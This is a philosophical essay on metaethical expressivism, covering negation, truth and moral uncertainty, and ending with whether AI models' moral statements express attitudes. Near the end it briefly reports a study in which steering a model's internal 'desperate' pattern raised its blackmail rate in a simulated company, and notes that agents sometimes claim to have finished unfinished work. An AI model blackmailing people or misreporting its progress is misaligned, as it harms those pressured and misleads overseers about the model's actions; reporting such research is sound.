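Another worry is that a clash between attitudes isn't a logical contradiction. Someone who disapproves of murder and tolerates it may be confused or torn without breaking a law of logic. Baker and Woods reply that realists have a similar problem. "This is water" and "this is not H2O" can't both be true, but we need chemistry to know that. "This is water" and "this is not water" are logically inconsistent because we can tell that they conflict just by understanding "not". Realists therefore have to look at a sentence's words, as well as what would make it true, to decide which inconsistencies are logical. Expressivists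 can do the same by saying that attitudes clash in a general way, and that two sentences are logically inconsistent when their form and logical words guarantee such a clash.

This removes a reason for thinking that expressivists must fail, but Baker and Woods don't claim to have a theory of what "not wrong" means. The familiar examples show that different attitudes can clash, but they don't show that there is a state of tolerance that clashes with disapproval. Expressivists who accept the argument still have to say what that state is, and how to avoid positing a new state for every longer sentence.

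### Assent, dissent and disapproval

Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, try to do this with a few basic attitudes. They combine expressivism with Brandom's inferentialism and explain a word by the attitudes people may infer from its use.

Their account of "not" comes from bilateral logic, which has rules for rejecting claims as well as for asserting them. Timothy Smiley accepted Frege's point that "not" isn't itself a sign of rejection, but pointed out in 1996 that we can reject a claim without using "not", by asking ourselves a question and answering "no". We can also reason with such answers. If we answer "yes" to "If the shop is open, are the lights on?" and "no" to "Are the lights on?", we can answer "no" to "Is the shop open?" We don't need a theory of negation to see that this reasoning is good.

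Incurvati and Schlöder call the attitude behind "yes" assent and the attitude behind "no" dissent. They add weak assent, the attitude behind "perhaps". Dissent from a claim can be weaker than assent to its negation. If Alice says that X or Y will win the election, Bob may answer, "No, X or Y or Z will." He dissents from her claim without thinking that X and Y will both lose. If Z then drops out, he can accept what she said without changing his mind.

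These are the rules that matter for "not wrong":

1. It is inconsistent to assent to a claim and dissent from it.
2. Anyone who assents to a claim is committed to weak assent to it.
3. Weak assent to "not P" commits a person to dissent from P, and vice versa.
4. Weak assent to P commits a person to assent to "it might be that P", and vice versa.
5. Assent to "murder is wrong" commits a person to disapproval of murder, and vice versa.

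Suppose Bob says that murder is not wrong. He assents to "murder is not wrong", so rule 2 commits him to weak assent to it, and rule 3 commits him to dissent from "murder is wrong". If he also disapproves of murder, rule 5 commits him to assent to "murder is wrong", and rule 1 makes his position inconsistent. This explanation assumes only a clash between assent and dissent, which would also explain why "grass is green" and "grass is not green" are inconsistent. Incurvati and Schlöder don't need tolerance as a further basic attitude. They don't need new attitudes for longer sentences either, since people assent to or dissent from complex claims just as they do simple ones.

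"Murder might be wrong" no longer means the same as "murder is wrong". By rule 4, someone who says that murder might be wrong is committed only to weak assent to "murder is wrong". She isn't committed to disapproving of murder, because rule 5 requires full assent for that. The rules also separate "murder is not wrong" from "murder might not be wrong". Both involve dissent from "murder is wrong", but someone who says that murder might not be wrong could come to think it is wrong after learning something new, as Bob did about the election, whereas someone who says that it is not wrong would have to change his mind.

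Incurvati and Schlöder admit that they don't explain why assent clashes with dissent. They reply that Schroeder also has to assume, without explanation, that a claim and its negation can't both be true and that some attitudes transmit inconsistency. This reply seems fair for "not". They also need a separate rule that nothing is both right and wrong, which they treat as part of what people know about those words.

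Rule 5 needs more defence. People disapprove of loud ties and bad grammar without thinking them wrong, so "disapproval" must mean a more specific attitude. If we identify that attitude as the one that goes with calling an act wrong, we learn little from the rule about what "wrong" means. If we identify it another way, we need a reason to think that everyone who has it is committed to calling the act wrong. A cognitivist could also accept the rule and say that assent to "murder is wrong" is a belief that commits people to disapproval.

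Like Chrisman's theory, Incurvati and Schlöder's rules concern what people are committed to, and leave open what goes on in Bob's mind. Andrew Alwood hoped to explain normative language by speech acts, but Schroeder made the relevant point that we would still need to know why thinking that stealing isn't wrong conflicts with thinking that it is. *Being For* at least gives an answer. *Reasoning with Attitude* (2023) extends Incurvati and Schlöder's approach, inferential expressivism, to words such as "good", "if" and "probable".

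*Handling Rejection* describes more concretely what someone does when she permits an act. "Bob may stand up" expresses a commitment to object if anyone orders Bob to stay seated, much as "it might be raining" expresses a commitment to object to any assertion that rules out rain. This is recognisably a kind of tolerance, and it clashes with ordering Bob to sit. The paper treats acceptance and rejection as basic in its theory of meaning. It explains separately why they clash, on the grounds that certain combinations of attitudes prevent those attitudes from working properly. It also explains rejecting a claim as being committed to not accepting it, which uses the word "not". The definitions that other philosophers prefer use the word too, since a truth table defines "not P" as true when P is not true.

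## Can an ought-claim be true, mistaken or uncertain if it expresses a plan?

People call moral claims true, say that they know them, worry that they have got them wrong, and feel surer of some than of others. Ayer denied that "stealing is wrong" could be true or false, but most expressivists now want to keep talking about moral claims in these ways. They therefore have to explain what someone is doing when she says that her own view of what to do might be mistaken.

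### "It is true that lying is wrong"

On one traditional view, a sentence is true if it corresponds to a fact, which is awkward for anyone who thinks "lying is wrong" doesn't describe one. Minimalists think that calling a sentence true commits us to much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several versions of this view. Frank Ramsey held in 1927 that to call a sentence true is just to assert it. Others claim only that we can generally replace "'lying is wrong' is true" with "lying is wrong". Paul Horwich's version concerns propositions, which are what sentences express. On his version, we should accept every claim of the form "the proposition that P is true if and only if P".

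Any of these versions lets an expressivist call moral claims true. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, so does "it is true that lying is wrong". The word "true" is still useful because it lets people agree with claims they can't list. A man who says that everything his grandmother taught him about honesty is true accepts all she taught him about it, including the parts he has forgotten. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, describes how expressivists treat "fact" and "property" in the same way. For them, "it is a fact that eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat has the property of being wrong" are longer ways of saying that eating meat is wrong.

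Blackburn's quasi-realism is more ambitious. As Wright (1985) notes in *Review Spreading the Word*, it covers every form of speech we use for stating facts, and Blackburn wants to show why people who only have attitudes would need such talk. Suppose a woman says that her sister knows that hitting children is wrong. Since nobody can know something false, the woman shares her sister's disapproval. On Blackburn's account, she also thinks that no improvement in her sister's outlook, such as more information or imagination, would overturn it. For Gibbard, to say that the sister knows what to do is, roughly, to plan to rely on her judgment. Both accounts let us deny that a man knows hitting children is wrong if he disapproves of it only because a fortune-teller told him to, and neither explains the sister's knowledge by saying that she has detected a moral fact.

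### Wrong even if everyone approved

Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, traces realism partly to the modest thought that what is true doesn't depend on what anyone actually believes about it. Expressivists seem to have trouble with this thought because they explain moral claims by people's attitudes, which change. This raises the question of whether kicking dogs would stop being wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

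Blackburn answers that "kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it" is itself a moral claim about an imagined society. A speaker who makes it disapproves of kicking dogs in that society as well as her own, because the dogs would still be in pain. In Gibbard's terms, she plans not to kick dogs even if she enjoys it and her neighbours applaud. Someone who says that kicking dogs would be fine if everybody approved also expresses a moral view, but it is a nasty one that expressivism doesn't commit anyone to.

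A critic may object that she was asking about wrongness itself, not about what we condemn. Blackburn thinks there is no such further question. He can grant that nobody would judge kicking dogs to be wrong if everyone approved of it. That is a claim about people's judgments, so it doesn't follow that kicking dogs would be all right.

This seems a good answer to the charge that expressivism makes morality depend on our opinions. But it doesn't help anyone show that her opinions are correct. A man who thinks honour requires him to fight duels can say, just as sincerely, that it would require this even if everyone found duels ridiculous.

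### Is Bob hiyo?

If minimalism makes it so easy for a claim to be true, expressivists might hope that it also solves the embedding problem. "Lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong, and this truth condition would let them explain "if lying is wrong" in the same way as "if grass is green".

James Dreier invented a word to show that this is too quick. Suppose people say "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of "Bob is tall", and we know when to use it. We can add the usual rules of inference for "and", "or" and "if", and we can say that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. Now consider "if Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about". By the rules, anyone who accepts this and also accepts "Bob is hiyo" may conclude that there is a dingo about. But we have no idea what someone who accepted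 only the conditional would be thinking.

Saying "Bob is hiyo" hails Bob, but there is no state of mind of thinking that he is hiyo, so nobody can privately conclude that he is or wonder whether he is. A plan, by contrast, is a state of mind that a person can agree or disagree with, as Schroeter and Schroeter (2005) explain on Gibbard's behalf in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*. A woman who decides on Monday to catch Tuesday's eight o'clock flight can wake at six and either stand by the plan or reject it, but she can't agree or disagree with a headache or with having hailed someone. So the hiyo example counts against expressivists who rely on minimalism alone, but not against those who also explain the attitude and how it combines with others. Minimalism then only adds the word "true" to their account.

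The paper *Minimalism and quasi-realism* argues the opposite, that minimalists can handle unasserted sentences more easily than Blackburn can. It also argues that Blackburn's picture of people projecting their attitudes onto the world makes sense only if some of our talk is not projection. If every sentence is true in the same minimal way, it is hard to say what distinguishes projection from other talk.

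### What would still separate an expressivist from a realist?

If quasi-realism succeeds completely, the expressivist and the realist both say that lying is wrong, that this is a fact, that they believe it, and that lying would still be wrong if nobody thought so. Dreier called this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004, because minimalism about truth had spread to facts, properties and beliefs, and had left the two sides with nothing to disagree about.

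He answered by comparing how each side explains what it is to make a moral judgment. We can't explain what it is for a chemist to have thoughts about magnesium without mentioning magnesium. Realists think the same is true of wrongness, so they will explain what makes it the case that Nora thinks lying is wrong by mentioning the property of wrongness and her relation to it. An expressivist will mention Nora's plans and feelings about lying. The expressivist may add that lying really is wrong, but that is her own moral opinion and not part of her explanation of Nora's.

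Blackburn had used a broader test of this kind. Wright (1989), in *Misunderstandings Made Manifest*, reports that for Blackburn a realist thinks we need a real order of objective facts to explain some part of our practice, while a quasi-realist thinks we can explain all of it without one. Dreier's narrower test has the advantage that it doesn't count an expressivist as a realist merely for saying that slaves rebelled because slavery was unjust. People do say this, and she may want to agree, since the cruelty that she condemns as unjust did drive people to rebel.

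The test is harder to apply to Gibbard's later work. If saying what Nora means by "wrong" is already making a normative claim, then his explanation of her judgment does contain an "ought". In the 2022 volume on Gibbard that contains Silk's paper on "ought" and "must", Dreier asks what happens to expressivism in that case. Two other contributors offer different ways of distinguishing expressivism from realism. Billy Dunaway thinks realists about a subject differ from their rivals in treating it as more fundamental. An expressivist could then say everything a realist says about wrongness without treating it as one of the more basic features of reality. Tristram McPherson argues that expressivists don't need minimalism. In his view, it has more serious drawbacks for them than they realise, and they could explain away the considerations that seem to require it.

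### Has Gibbard become a realist?

In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard argued that his theory leads to a kind of realism. A planner has to be able to recognise the situations she plans for, so her plans must describe them in ordinary factual terms, and she can't plan to treat two exactly similar situations differently. The goddess Hera, for example, has a complete plan for living, which is always to do what gives the agent most pleasure. On her plan, an act is the thing to do exactly when it has a certain natural property, that of giving most pleasure. Joe has made up his mind about very little, but every complete plan he could adopt without changing his mind would also pick out the thing to do by some natural property, perhaps a very complicated one. He is therefore committed to there being such a property, although he can't say what it is. Gibbard thinks that identifying it is a task for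 moral inquiry, not the study of language, just as finding out what water is was a task for chemists.

Schroeter and Schroeter think realists should decline the offer. Realists hold that everyone who uses "right" competently picks out the same property, however much their opinions differ, and that a person's present judgment may be false. To test whether Gibbard can say this, they imagine Andy, who cares only about clasping his hands as often as possible, and Greta, who cares only about counting blades of grass. Each uses the word "zing" for whatever he or she plans to do. On Gibbard's theory, "zing" means what "the thing to do" means, so if moral philosophers establish that the right acts are those that help human beings flourish, Andy has been talking about human flourishing all along. But nothing in his use of the word connects it with flourishing, and he isn't disposed to revise his plans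 in that direction. It would be more natural to say that his word stands for clasping hands and Greta's for counting grass. Similarly, if a man calls whatever he is about to drink "retaw", the word doesn't mean water, even if he mostly drinks water.

Gibbard can reply that Hera doesn't think her judgments make acts right. Zeus plans to pursue glory instead of pleasure, and she thinks he is mistaken about what to do. She will also insist that everyone's word stands for the same property, the one her own plans favour. Zeus will insist on this too, but with a different property in mind. Schroeter and Schroeter object that realists want a neutral explanation of how the two gods can talk about the same thing, and that Gibbard's theory offers only the plans of particular planners.

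Gibbard could take sides and say which property it is, but he would then be speaking as one more planner. An expressivist will answer that nobody can find out what is right without taking sides. This answer is hard to accept for anyone with realist sympathies, but it shows that expressivism hasn't collapsed into realism. By Dreier's test, Gibbard is still an expressivist, because his account of what Hera and Zeus think doesn't mention a property they are both thinking about. The other part of the objection is more troubling, because it isn't clear how Hera can wonder whether she herself is wrong, even though she can easily say that Zeus is.

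### Could our most stable convictions be mistaken?

If Ruth thinks that eating meat is wrong, minimalism about truth entitles her to say that it is true that eating meat is wrong. But as Gamester points out, this only restates her opinion, and gives her no way to make sense of the thought that the truth might differ from what she thinks.

Blackburn's suggestion begins with the qualities we admire in people who make moral judgments, such as being well informed, imaginative and coherent. Ruth knows that other people lack some of these qualities and that their opinions are worse as a result. She would be "unpardonably smug", in Blackburn's phrase, to suppose she was the exception. When she worries that she may be wrong about meat, she is worrying that she would change her mind if her outlook improved.

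Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), agreed that this covers many of our worries about moral error, but argued that it fails for our deepest convictions. A conviction is stable, in the sense used here, if no improvement would lead the person to give it up. Suppose Karl has a stable conviction that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Ruth can still think he is mistaken, because she only has to disagree with him. But if her own conviction is stable, then on Blackburn's account, thinking that it might be mistaken would mean thinking that an improvement might change a conviction that no improvement would change. So Ruth can know in advance that she is safe from a kind of error to which Karl is exposed, and Karl can say the same about her, which looks smugger than anything Blackburn was trying to avoid.

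Blackburn replied in 2009 that he had described what people do when they worry about their mistakes, and had never defined a mistake as an opinion that improvement would overturn. He saw no reason for Ruth to accept that any conviction is true if nothing she could recognise as an improvement would dislodge it. Her ideas about what counts as an improvement may be poor. A man brought up to despise pity will count every loss of pity as progress, and Ruth can fear that something similar has happened to her.

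This reply is good if "stable" means surviving every change that Ruth would now call an improvement. But Egan can ask about changes that really are improvements, whatever Ruth thinks of them. It sounds coherent to say that a conviction might survive all of those and still be false, and realists can easily say it. Blackburn's account of worry gives this thought no content when Ruth has it about herself. Expressivists could accept that there is nothing here to worry about, but they would then have to give up a small part of ordinary moral talk, or what some people take to be part of it.

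Gamester thinks expressivists can do better by saying what makes a moral judgment correct without appealing to facts it represents. He starts with someone successfully thinking a moral question through. Ruth improves her outlook by her present standards. The new outlook may include new standards, by which she improves it again, and so on. Some of the outlooks she could reach this way are stable points for the judgment that eating meat is wrong, meaning no further improvement would remove it. There may also be stable points without the judgment, since the order in which she reads books and meets people could affect where she ends up. Gamester says her possible outlooks favour the judgment if she can always still reach a stable point for it, wherever her improvements have taken her.

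He responds to the charge of smugness by appealing to indeterminacy. When two reasonable outlooks disagree at the deepest level, it may be indeterminate which is correct. Ruth then no longer claims a protection from error that she denies to Karl. But she also seems to lose something, because she thought Karl was simply wrong about meat and now has to say that the matter may be indeterminate. She can still be firm about outlooks that aren't reasonable, such as a slave-owner's, but calling an outlook unreasonable is another normative judgment, and she may wonder whether that judgment is correct.

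### Innocent mistakes

An innocent mistake is one that we partly endorse. *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth 2014) gives the example of a man who plans a holiday at the shore because he has good reason to believe, falsely, that workers have cleared up the damage from last year's hurricane. Gibbard thinks people can also make innocent mistakes without being wrong about any such fact. He considers Socrates, who could have escaped from prison but drank the hemlock. Suppose that even after both had reflected as calmly as possible, Socrates would have judged it best to drink and his wife Xanthippe would have judged that he should escape. When she asks what to do if she is Socrates, she relies on her own best judgment and concludes that she should escape. But when she asks how she should make the decision if she is Socrates, she thinks that he should trust his best judgment, and so should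 plan to drink. She can then say that Socrates decided in the right way but did the wrong thing.

Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, argues that Xanthippe's position makes no sense. Any reason she has to trust Socrates about what to plan is equally a reason to trust him about what to do. Reasons to plan something and reasons to do it can differ in special cases. In a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, someone offers a large prize for intending to drink a toxin that causes a day's illness, and will award it before the time comes to drink. That gives a person a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. Socrates' case is different because he has no prize to gain from planning.

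Daskal's harder case is a psychopath called Mortis, who would prefer to murder even after ideal reflection and who can't recognise anyone as a better adviser than himself. Daskal thinks that anyone planning what to do if they were Mortis, with Mortis's mind, must conclude that murder is the thing to do. But murder is still wrong in this case, and if "wrong" expresses a plan, it seems no plan remains for it to express.

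If we planned for Mortis's situation but with our own minds, each of us would be planning for a different situation, and we would no longer disagree with someone who admired Mortis. We could say instead that Mortis ought to feel guilty, or that other people ought to resent him. But if Mortis's mind determines what he should do, it presumably also determines what he should feel, and we would have to conclude that he should feel no guilt. For the same reason, Portis, another man with a mind like his, should feel no resentment. So a person who condemns Mortis ends up with the same plans as a person who applauds him.

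Kurth defends Gibbard on both points. He agrees that Xanthippe's position would be incoherent if she doubted her own judgment. But suppose a woman is confident that her friend should holiday in the mountains. She can set that conclusion aside and ask how she would plan for being her friend if she didn't trust her own judgment. Perhaps she would then follow her friend's considered preference for the shore. She can still be confident about the mountains, so she can call the friend's plan sensible and mistaken. On Mortis, Kurth replies that we assess planners as well as plans. We need views about whose judgment to trust, and Gibbard requires a trustworthy judge to have a normal mental constitution as well as being informed and calm. Even if murder is the plan for being Mortis, we can say among ourselves that his judgment is worthless. Kurth grants that we couldn't say this to Mortis without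 browbeating him, and that this is a modest kind of objectivity, but he thinks critics who demand more are assuming that expressivism is false.

This explains how we can condemn Mortis as a judge, but Daskal wanted to say that the murder itself was wrong. Kurth tentatively suggests a simpler reply in a footnote. We would murder if we had Mortis's mind, but that is a prediction, not a plan for what to do in his place. This reply looks stronger than Kurth allows. Daskal says that "buy low, sell high" is a defective plan because nobody can tell at the time whether the price is low. "Kill nobody" doesn't have this defect, because Mortis knows which acts are killings, even if he can't see why he should refrain from them. So we can plan not to kill if we are Mortis, and we never had to agree that murder was the thing for him to do.

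### How sure, how bad and how settled

People also hold moral views with different degrees of confidence. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that non-cognitivists can't explain this. A moral judgment varies in how certain the person is of it, how important she takes the matter to be, and how stable her opinion is under new information. A desire seems to vary only in strength and stability. If moral judgments are desires, these two features can't account for all three kinds of variation.

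Suppose Ana and Ben are both wondering whether to eat meat.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| How sure they are that eating meat is wrong | 40% | 80% |
| How bad they think it is, if it is wrong | 10 | 5 |
| How stable their opinion is | Very stable: she has read everything she can find | Unstable: one good article could change his mind |

If Ana and Ben weigh the badness of eating meat by how likely they think it is to be wrong, each has a reason of strength 4 to avoid it (0.4 × 10 for Ana and 0.8 × 5 for Ben). They will turn down the same burgers, so we might say their desires to avoid meat are equally strong, but their moral views are very different. If both became certain that eating meat was wrong, Ana's reason to avoid it would rise from 4 to 10 and Ben's only from 4 to 5. We could use strength to represent importance alone, but then we would have nothing to represent certainty. Stability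 can't represent it, because Ana's opinion is more stable than Ben's even though she is less certain.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge both replied by treating the certainty as confidence in an ordinary belief. For Lenman, roughly, Ana is 40% confident that an improved version of herself would disapprove of eating meat, and the importance is how strongly that improved self would disapprove. Ridge could say that she is 40% confident that the standards she has committed herself to forbid it. Both replies give us three scales. But Ana may also be unsure whether those standards, or her improved self, would be right, and neither belief captures that uncertainty. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson raised an objection of this kind in 2009.

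Andrew Sepielli uses Schroeder's account of disapproval as being for blaming to distinguish how confident someone is that an act is wrong from how wrong she thinks it is. Her confidence is how strongly she is for blaming, and the wrongness is how much blame she is for. Ana, who is weakly for blaming meat-eaters severely, has little confidence that eating meat is seriously wrong, while Ben, who is strongly for blaming them mildly, is confident that it is slightly wrong. Schroeder separated being for from blaming in order to explain "not", and Sepielli gives the distinction a second use. But if Ana is 40% sure that eating meat is wrong, she should be 60% sure that it isn't, and it is unclear why the strengths of two practical attitudes should add up to 100%.

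Moral confidence also has to be comparable with confidence about other things. In *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, Fritz and McPherson observe that many people are surer of their views about the moral significance of homosexuality than of sums they have done in their heads. Sepielli can place both kinds of confidence on one scale, but only if he also accepts Schroeder's account of belief.

Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans suggest another reply. Ana could divide her confidence among the pairs, giving 40% to those whose plans strongly rule out eating meat. This handles moral and factual uncertainty together, and the percentages add up. The expressivist must then explain what it is to give a complete plan 40% of one's confidence. Ana's choices provide part of the answer. Suppose a meal with meat is worth 5 to both Ana and Ben, on the same scale as before. Both will eat it, since 5 is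 more than 4. If someone then offers them a reliable answer to whether eating meat is wrong, Ana should pay up to 2 for it, because there is a 40% chance that it would save her from doing something 5 worse than going without. Ben should pay nothing, because even if eating meat is wrong, the wrong would only cancel out the pleasure of the meal. So Ana and Ben behave differently although their desires to avoid meat are equally strong, and an expressivist can use such differences to explain what moral certainty is.

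But she still has to say what Ana would be paying for. It can't be information about a fact that makes eating meat wrong, if moral judgments don't describe such facts. Blackburn would presumably say Ana is paying to improve her outlook. Yet Ana has already read everything and doesn't expect to change her mind, so her doubt must concern improvements she will never be able to make.

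## When a machine says "you ought", does it express anything?

Suppose Ana, who can't decide whether eating meat is wrong, asks a chatbot, and it answers, "You ought to stop." She understands the sentence just as she would if a friend had said it. But expressivists explain "ought" by the attitudes, plans or commitments of the people who use the word, and it isn't clear that a chatbot has any.

"You ought" can keep its usual meaning whether or not the machine saying it expresses anything. An actor who says "you ought to stop" on stage isn't advising anyone, but his words mean what they usually do because their meaning comes from how English speakers use them. Chatbots learn to use "ought" from text that English speakers wrote. It is unclear whether a chatbot also expresses a state of its own, as a friend giving advice does, or is like the actor in expressing none.

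### What an engineer has to assume

*Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz 2016) argues that anyone who tries to build a machine that makes moral judgments must assume some view of what a moral judgment is. An engineer who believes in moral facts can hope to build a "moral microscope" that detects facts people have missed, while one who doesn't can only simulate what people do when they make moral judgments, much as a forecasting model simulates the weather.

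The engineer also needs a view about motivation. Internalists think that anyone who makes a moral judgment must be motivated by it to some degree. On their view, a machine that only sorted acts into right and wrong would be like Hare's amoralist, who uses "wrong" in inverted commas. The engineer would have to give the machine some motivation too, and Frank and Klincewicz find it mysterious what that could be. The job is easier for an engineer who accepts externalism, the view that a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it.

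Frank and Klincewicz looked for the combination of views that would be easiest to build into a machine, and chose antirealism, cognitivism and externalism. The resulting machine produces judgments with the structure of beliefs, whether or not any moral facts exist and whether or not it acts on what it says. This combination comes closest to fictionalism, the view that our moral claims are systematically mistaken but useful enough to keep making. They grant that being easy to build doesn't make a view correct.

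Part of their reasoning is out of date. They thought beliefs would be easier to build than desires because the AI techniques of the time mostly processed explicit sentences and symbols. Developers of language models adjust billions of numbers until the model responds as they want, rather than writing in beliefs as sentences. Because the same process shapes both what the model says and what it does, beliefs are no longer obviously easier to build than desires.

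In *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) compared the risks of building moral machines on realist and antirealist assumptions. If a realist machine, or moral microscope, gave a surprising answer, we would have no agreed way to tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake, since we can't test moral theories by experiment as we can test claims about molecules. A hospital that trusted it might give a liver to the wrong patient. An antirealist machine would be more like a food critic, whose opinions people can ignore if they don't share them. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that realism carries more serious risks, but that antirealism makes it unclear why anyone should build a moral adviser at all.

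Expressivists can resist both conclusions. Giving the liver to the wrong patient is just as bad even if the adviser never claimed to detect moral facts, and doctors may defer to a confident critic as readily as to a microscope. Blackburn can also explain why advice is worth having. Ana may want to hear from someone better informed than she is, or someone who notices when her opinions conflict.

An experiment that Klincewicz and Frank describe shows how such an adviser could help. Researchers asked people to choose between two programmes for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most preferred the gamble to 400 certain deaths. Klincewicz and Frank think an antirealist can see little difference between a bias like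 this and a moral belief. Gibbard could see one, because both descriptions are of the same situation, and a plan that favours the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other is inconsistent. A machine could point out the inconsistency to a health minister without detecting any moral facts. The 2016 paper mentions Gibbard's and Blackburn's views as alternatives to the simple division between realism and antirealism, but sets them aside.

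### Judging without feelings

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers future systems with an ethics of their own. By Lu's definition, such a system must be able to work out moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. None of this obviously requires emotions or desires. If such a system judged that genocide is wrong, a philosopher who thinks moral judgments express emotions or desires couldn't say what its judgment expressed. Lu thinks standard cognitivism fits just as badly, because the system might not have beliefs in the human sense either. Lu also doesn't think it would help to classify the system's moral sentences as commands or assertions, since philosophers define both partly by the speaker's state of mind.

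This is a good objection to Ayer but a much weaker one to Gibbard. Lu follows Bratman in describing a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to a course of action for a moral reason, and says that an AI system could have one without any feelings. That is very close to the state Gibbard's theory requires. Lu treats the intention as coming after the judgment, whereas for Gibbard, judging that one ought to do something is deciding to do it. But Gibbard could accept, without changing his theory, that Lu's imagined system makes ought-judgments.

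On Gibbard's account, a machine's use of "wrong" is harder to explain than its use of "ought", because he explains "wrong" by guilt and resentment. A system without feelings could still have views about when people should feel guilty, just as someone who never gambles can have views about when to bet. Whether it could think its own act wrong is less clear, since that would mean planning to have a feeling it can't have.

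Cognitivists can give Lu and Gibbard the same answer. If a state can count as an intention because of what it does in a system, another state can count as a belief for the same reason. It is also hard to see how a system could find inconsistencies among its principles without something that works like a belief.

Current language models may not be as free of emotion as this discussion assumes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The patterns also respond to text that doesn't name an emotion. For example, they changed when the researchers raised the painkiller dose in a message from safe to dangerous.

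The patterns also affect what the model does. In a simulated company, strengthening the pattern for "desperate" and suppressing the one for "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and doing the reverse reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues call this evidence of "functional emotions", but say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this goes too far. They don't require a body or consciousness, but they point out that fear in people does more than influence what they say. It narrows their attention, speeds up their decisions, changes what they are motivated to do, and lasts for a while. They see no such reorganisation in the model, which puts every word through the same fixed series of computations, and conclude that the researchers found only representations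 of emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets the evidence similarly. The pattern for guilt supports this reading, because it responds when a user writes that she forgot her mother's birthday, where the guilt is the user's. The point about fixed computations is weaker, because a frightened person's brain keeps its anatomy too, and what a language model takes from the earlier text changes with the context.

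Most expressivists, though, wouldn't count even a real emotion as a moral judgment. The man who resents losing the cake may think his resentment is unwarranted. Desperation that leads to blackmail is more like the addict's craving than like the thought that one ought to blackmail someone. The experiments matter here mainly because they show that a model's behavior depends on internal states that researchers can identify and change.

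### Does it only predict words?

Lu's argument concerns future systems. Lu says that current language models don't reason about morality at all, because they produce apparent moral judgments merely by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, likewise attributes their output to statistical word prediction. If the models did nothing more than this, their "you ought to stop" would express nothing.

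Language models produce text one token at a time, and developers first train them to predict text, but we can't infer from this what a model has to do to predict well. Anyone who could reliably predict a chess master's moves would have to be good at working out which moves are strong. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly point out that a desperate character in fiction acts differently from a calm one, so representing the character's desperation helps a model predict the text. Developers also later train models in other ways, for instance by rewarding them for completing a task.

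The claim is hardest to reconcile with what models now do over long tasks. People use them as agents, giving them a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent repairing a large program may work for hours. It typically writes a list of steps, tries a repair, runs a test, and changes the list when the test fails. This partly meets Bratman's demands on plans. The agent looks for means to its end, avoids repairs that would undo each other, and sticks to the goal through hundreds of actions. But agents sometimes forget an instruction halfway through, or announce that they have finished when they haven't.

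Lu cautions against relying too heavily on this evidence, because studies have found only a weak correlation between whether a model's intermediate text is correct and whether its final answer is. The reasoning a model writes down may therefore not be what produced its answer, and a list of steps may not be a plan. But we can also look at what the agent does when something goes wrong. If one repair fails and it finds another way to the same result, something in the system must be keeping track of that result.

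A model may keep track of its goals in a way unlike anything in a human planner. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, but the model can look back at what it represented earlier in the text. If it keeps track of its goals in the same way, it is like a man who remembers his plans only by rereading his diary. He still has plans, as long as the diary guides what he does.

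But having a plan isn't enough for an ought-judgment, or the child looking for blocks would be making one. Gibbard's planner also rules out preferring the alternatives, and she plans for situations she will never be in. An agent's success at repairing programs is therefore weak evidence about whether "you ought to stop" expresses a plan for being in Ana's position. It does undermine the general claim that these systems have no states that could play such a role.

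### An average of everyone's attitudes

Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026), proposes that language models express attitudes, but not their own. According to this "mechanical expressivism", a model that calls something unjust expresses a compressed average of the attitudes in the text it learned from. The model has no inner life or conscious feelings, so it has no approval or disapproval of its own to express.

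Dogkas reaches this view by first rejecting the idea that a language model could detect moral facts. Moral realists such as Richard Boyd think a person's moral judgments refer to moral facts because those facts help cause and correct the judgments. Dogkas thinks a language model only manipulates symbols, and so has no such connection to the world. But the connection can be indirect, as when historians know about Caesar's death because it affected what people wrote. If moral facts exist and influence what people write, they also influence models that learn from that writing.

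Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses Huw Price's distinction between representing something by tracking it in one's environment and representing it through a word's role in inference. Expressivists and Brandom never thought that "ought" represents anything in the first way. So they can't use a machine's failure to track moral facts as a reason to deny that it means what we mean by the word.

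An average attitude is also hard to make sense of. Suppose half the people who wrote about meat think eating it is wrong, and the other half think it isn't. On Schroeder's account, the first group is for blaming people who eat meat and the second is for not blaming them. There is no attitude halfway between these, and being undecided isn't their average, since nobody in either group is undecided.

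Language models don't always give the average view. The same model can write a sermon for a Victorian vicar and a speech for an animal rights activist. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Models therefore seem to draw on a range of outlooks rather than an average of them. Dogkas thinks training on human feedback then pushes models towards the majority view. It may, but a company can also train its model towards an outlook most people don't share.

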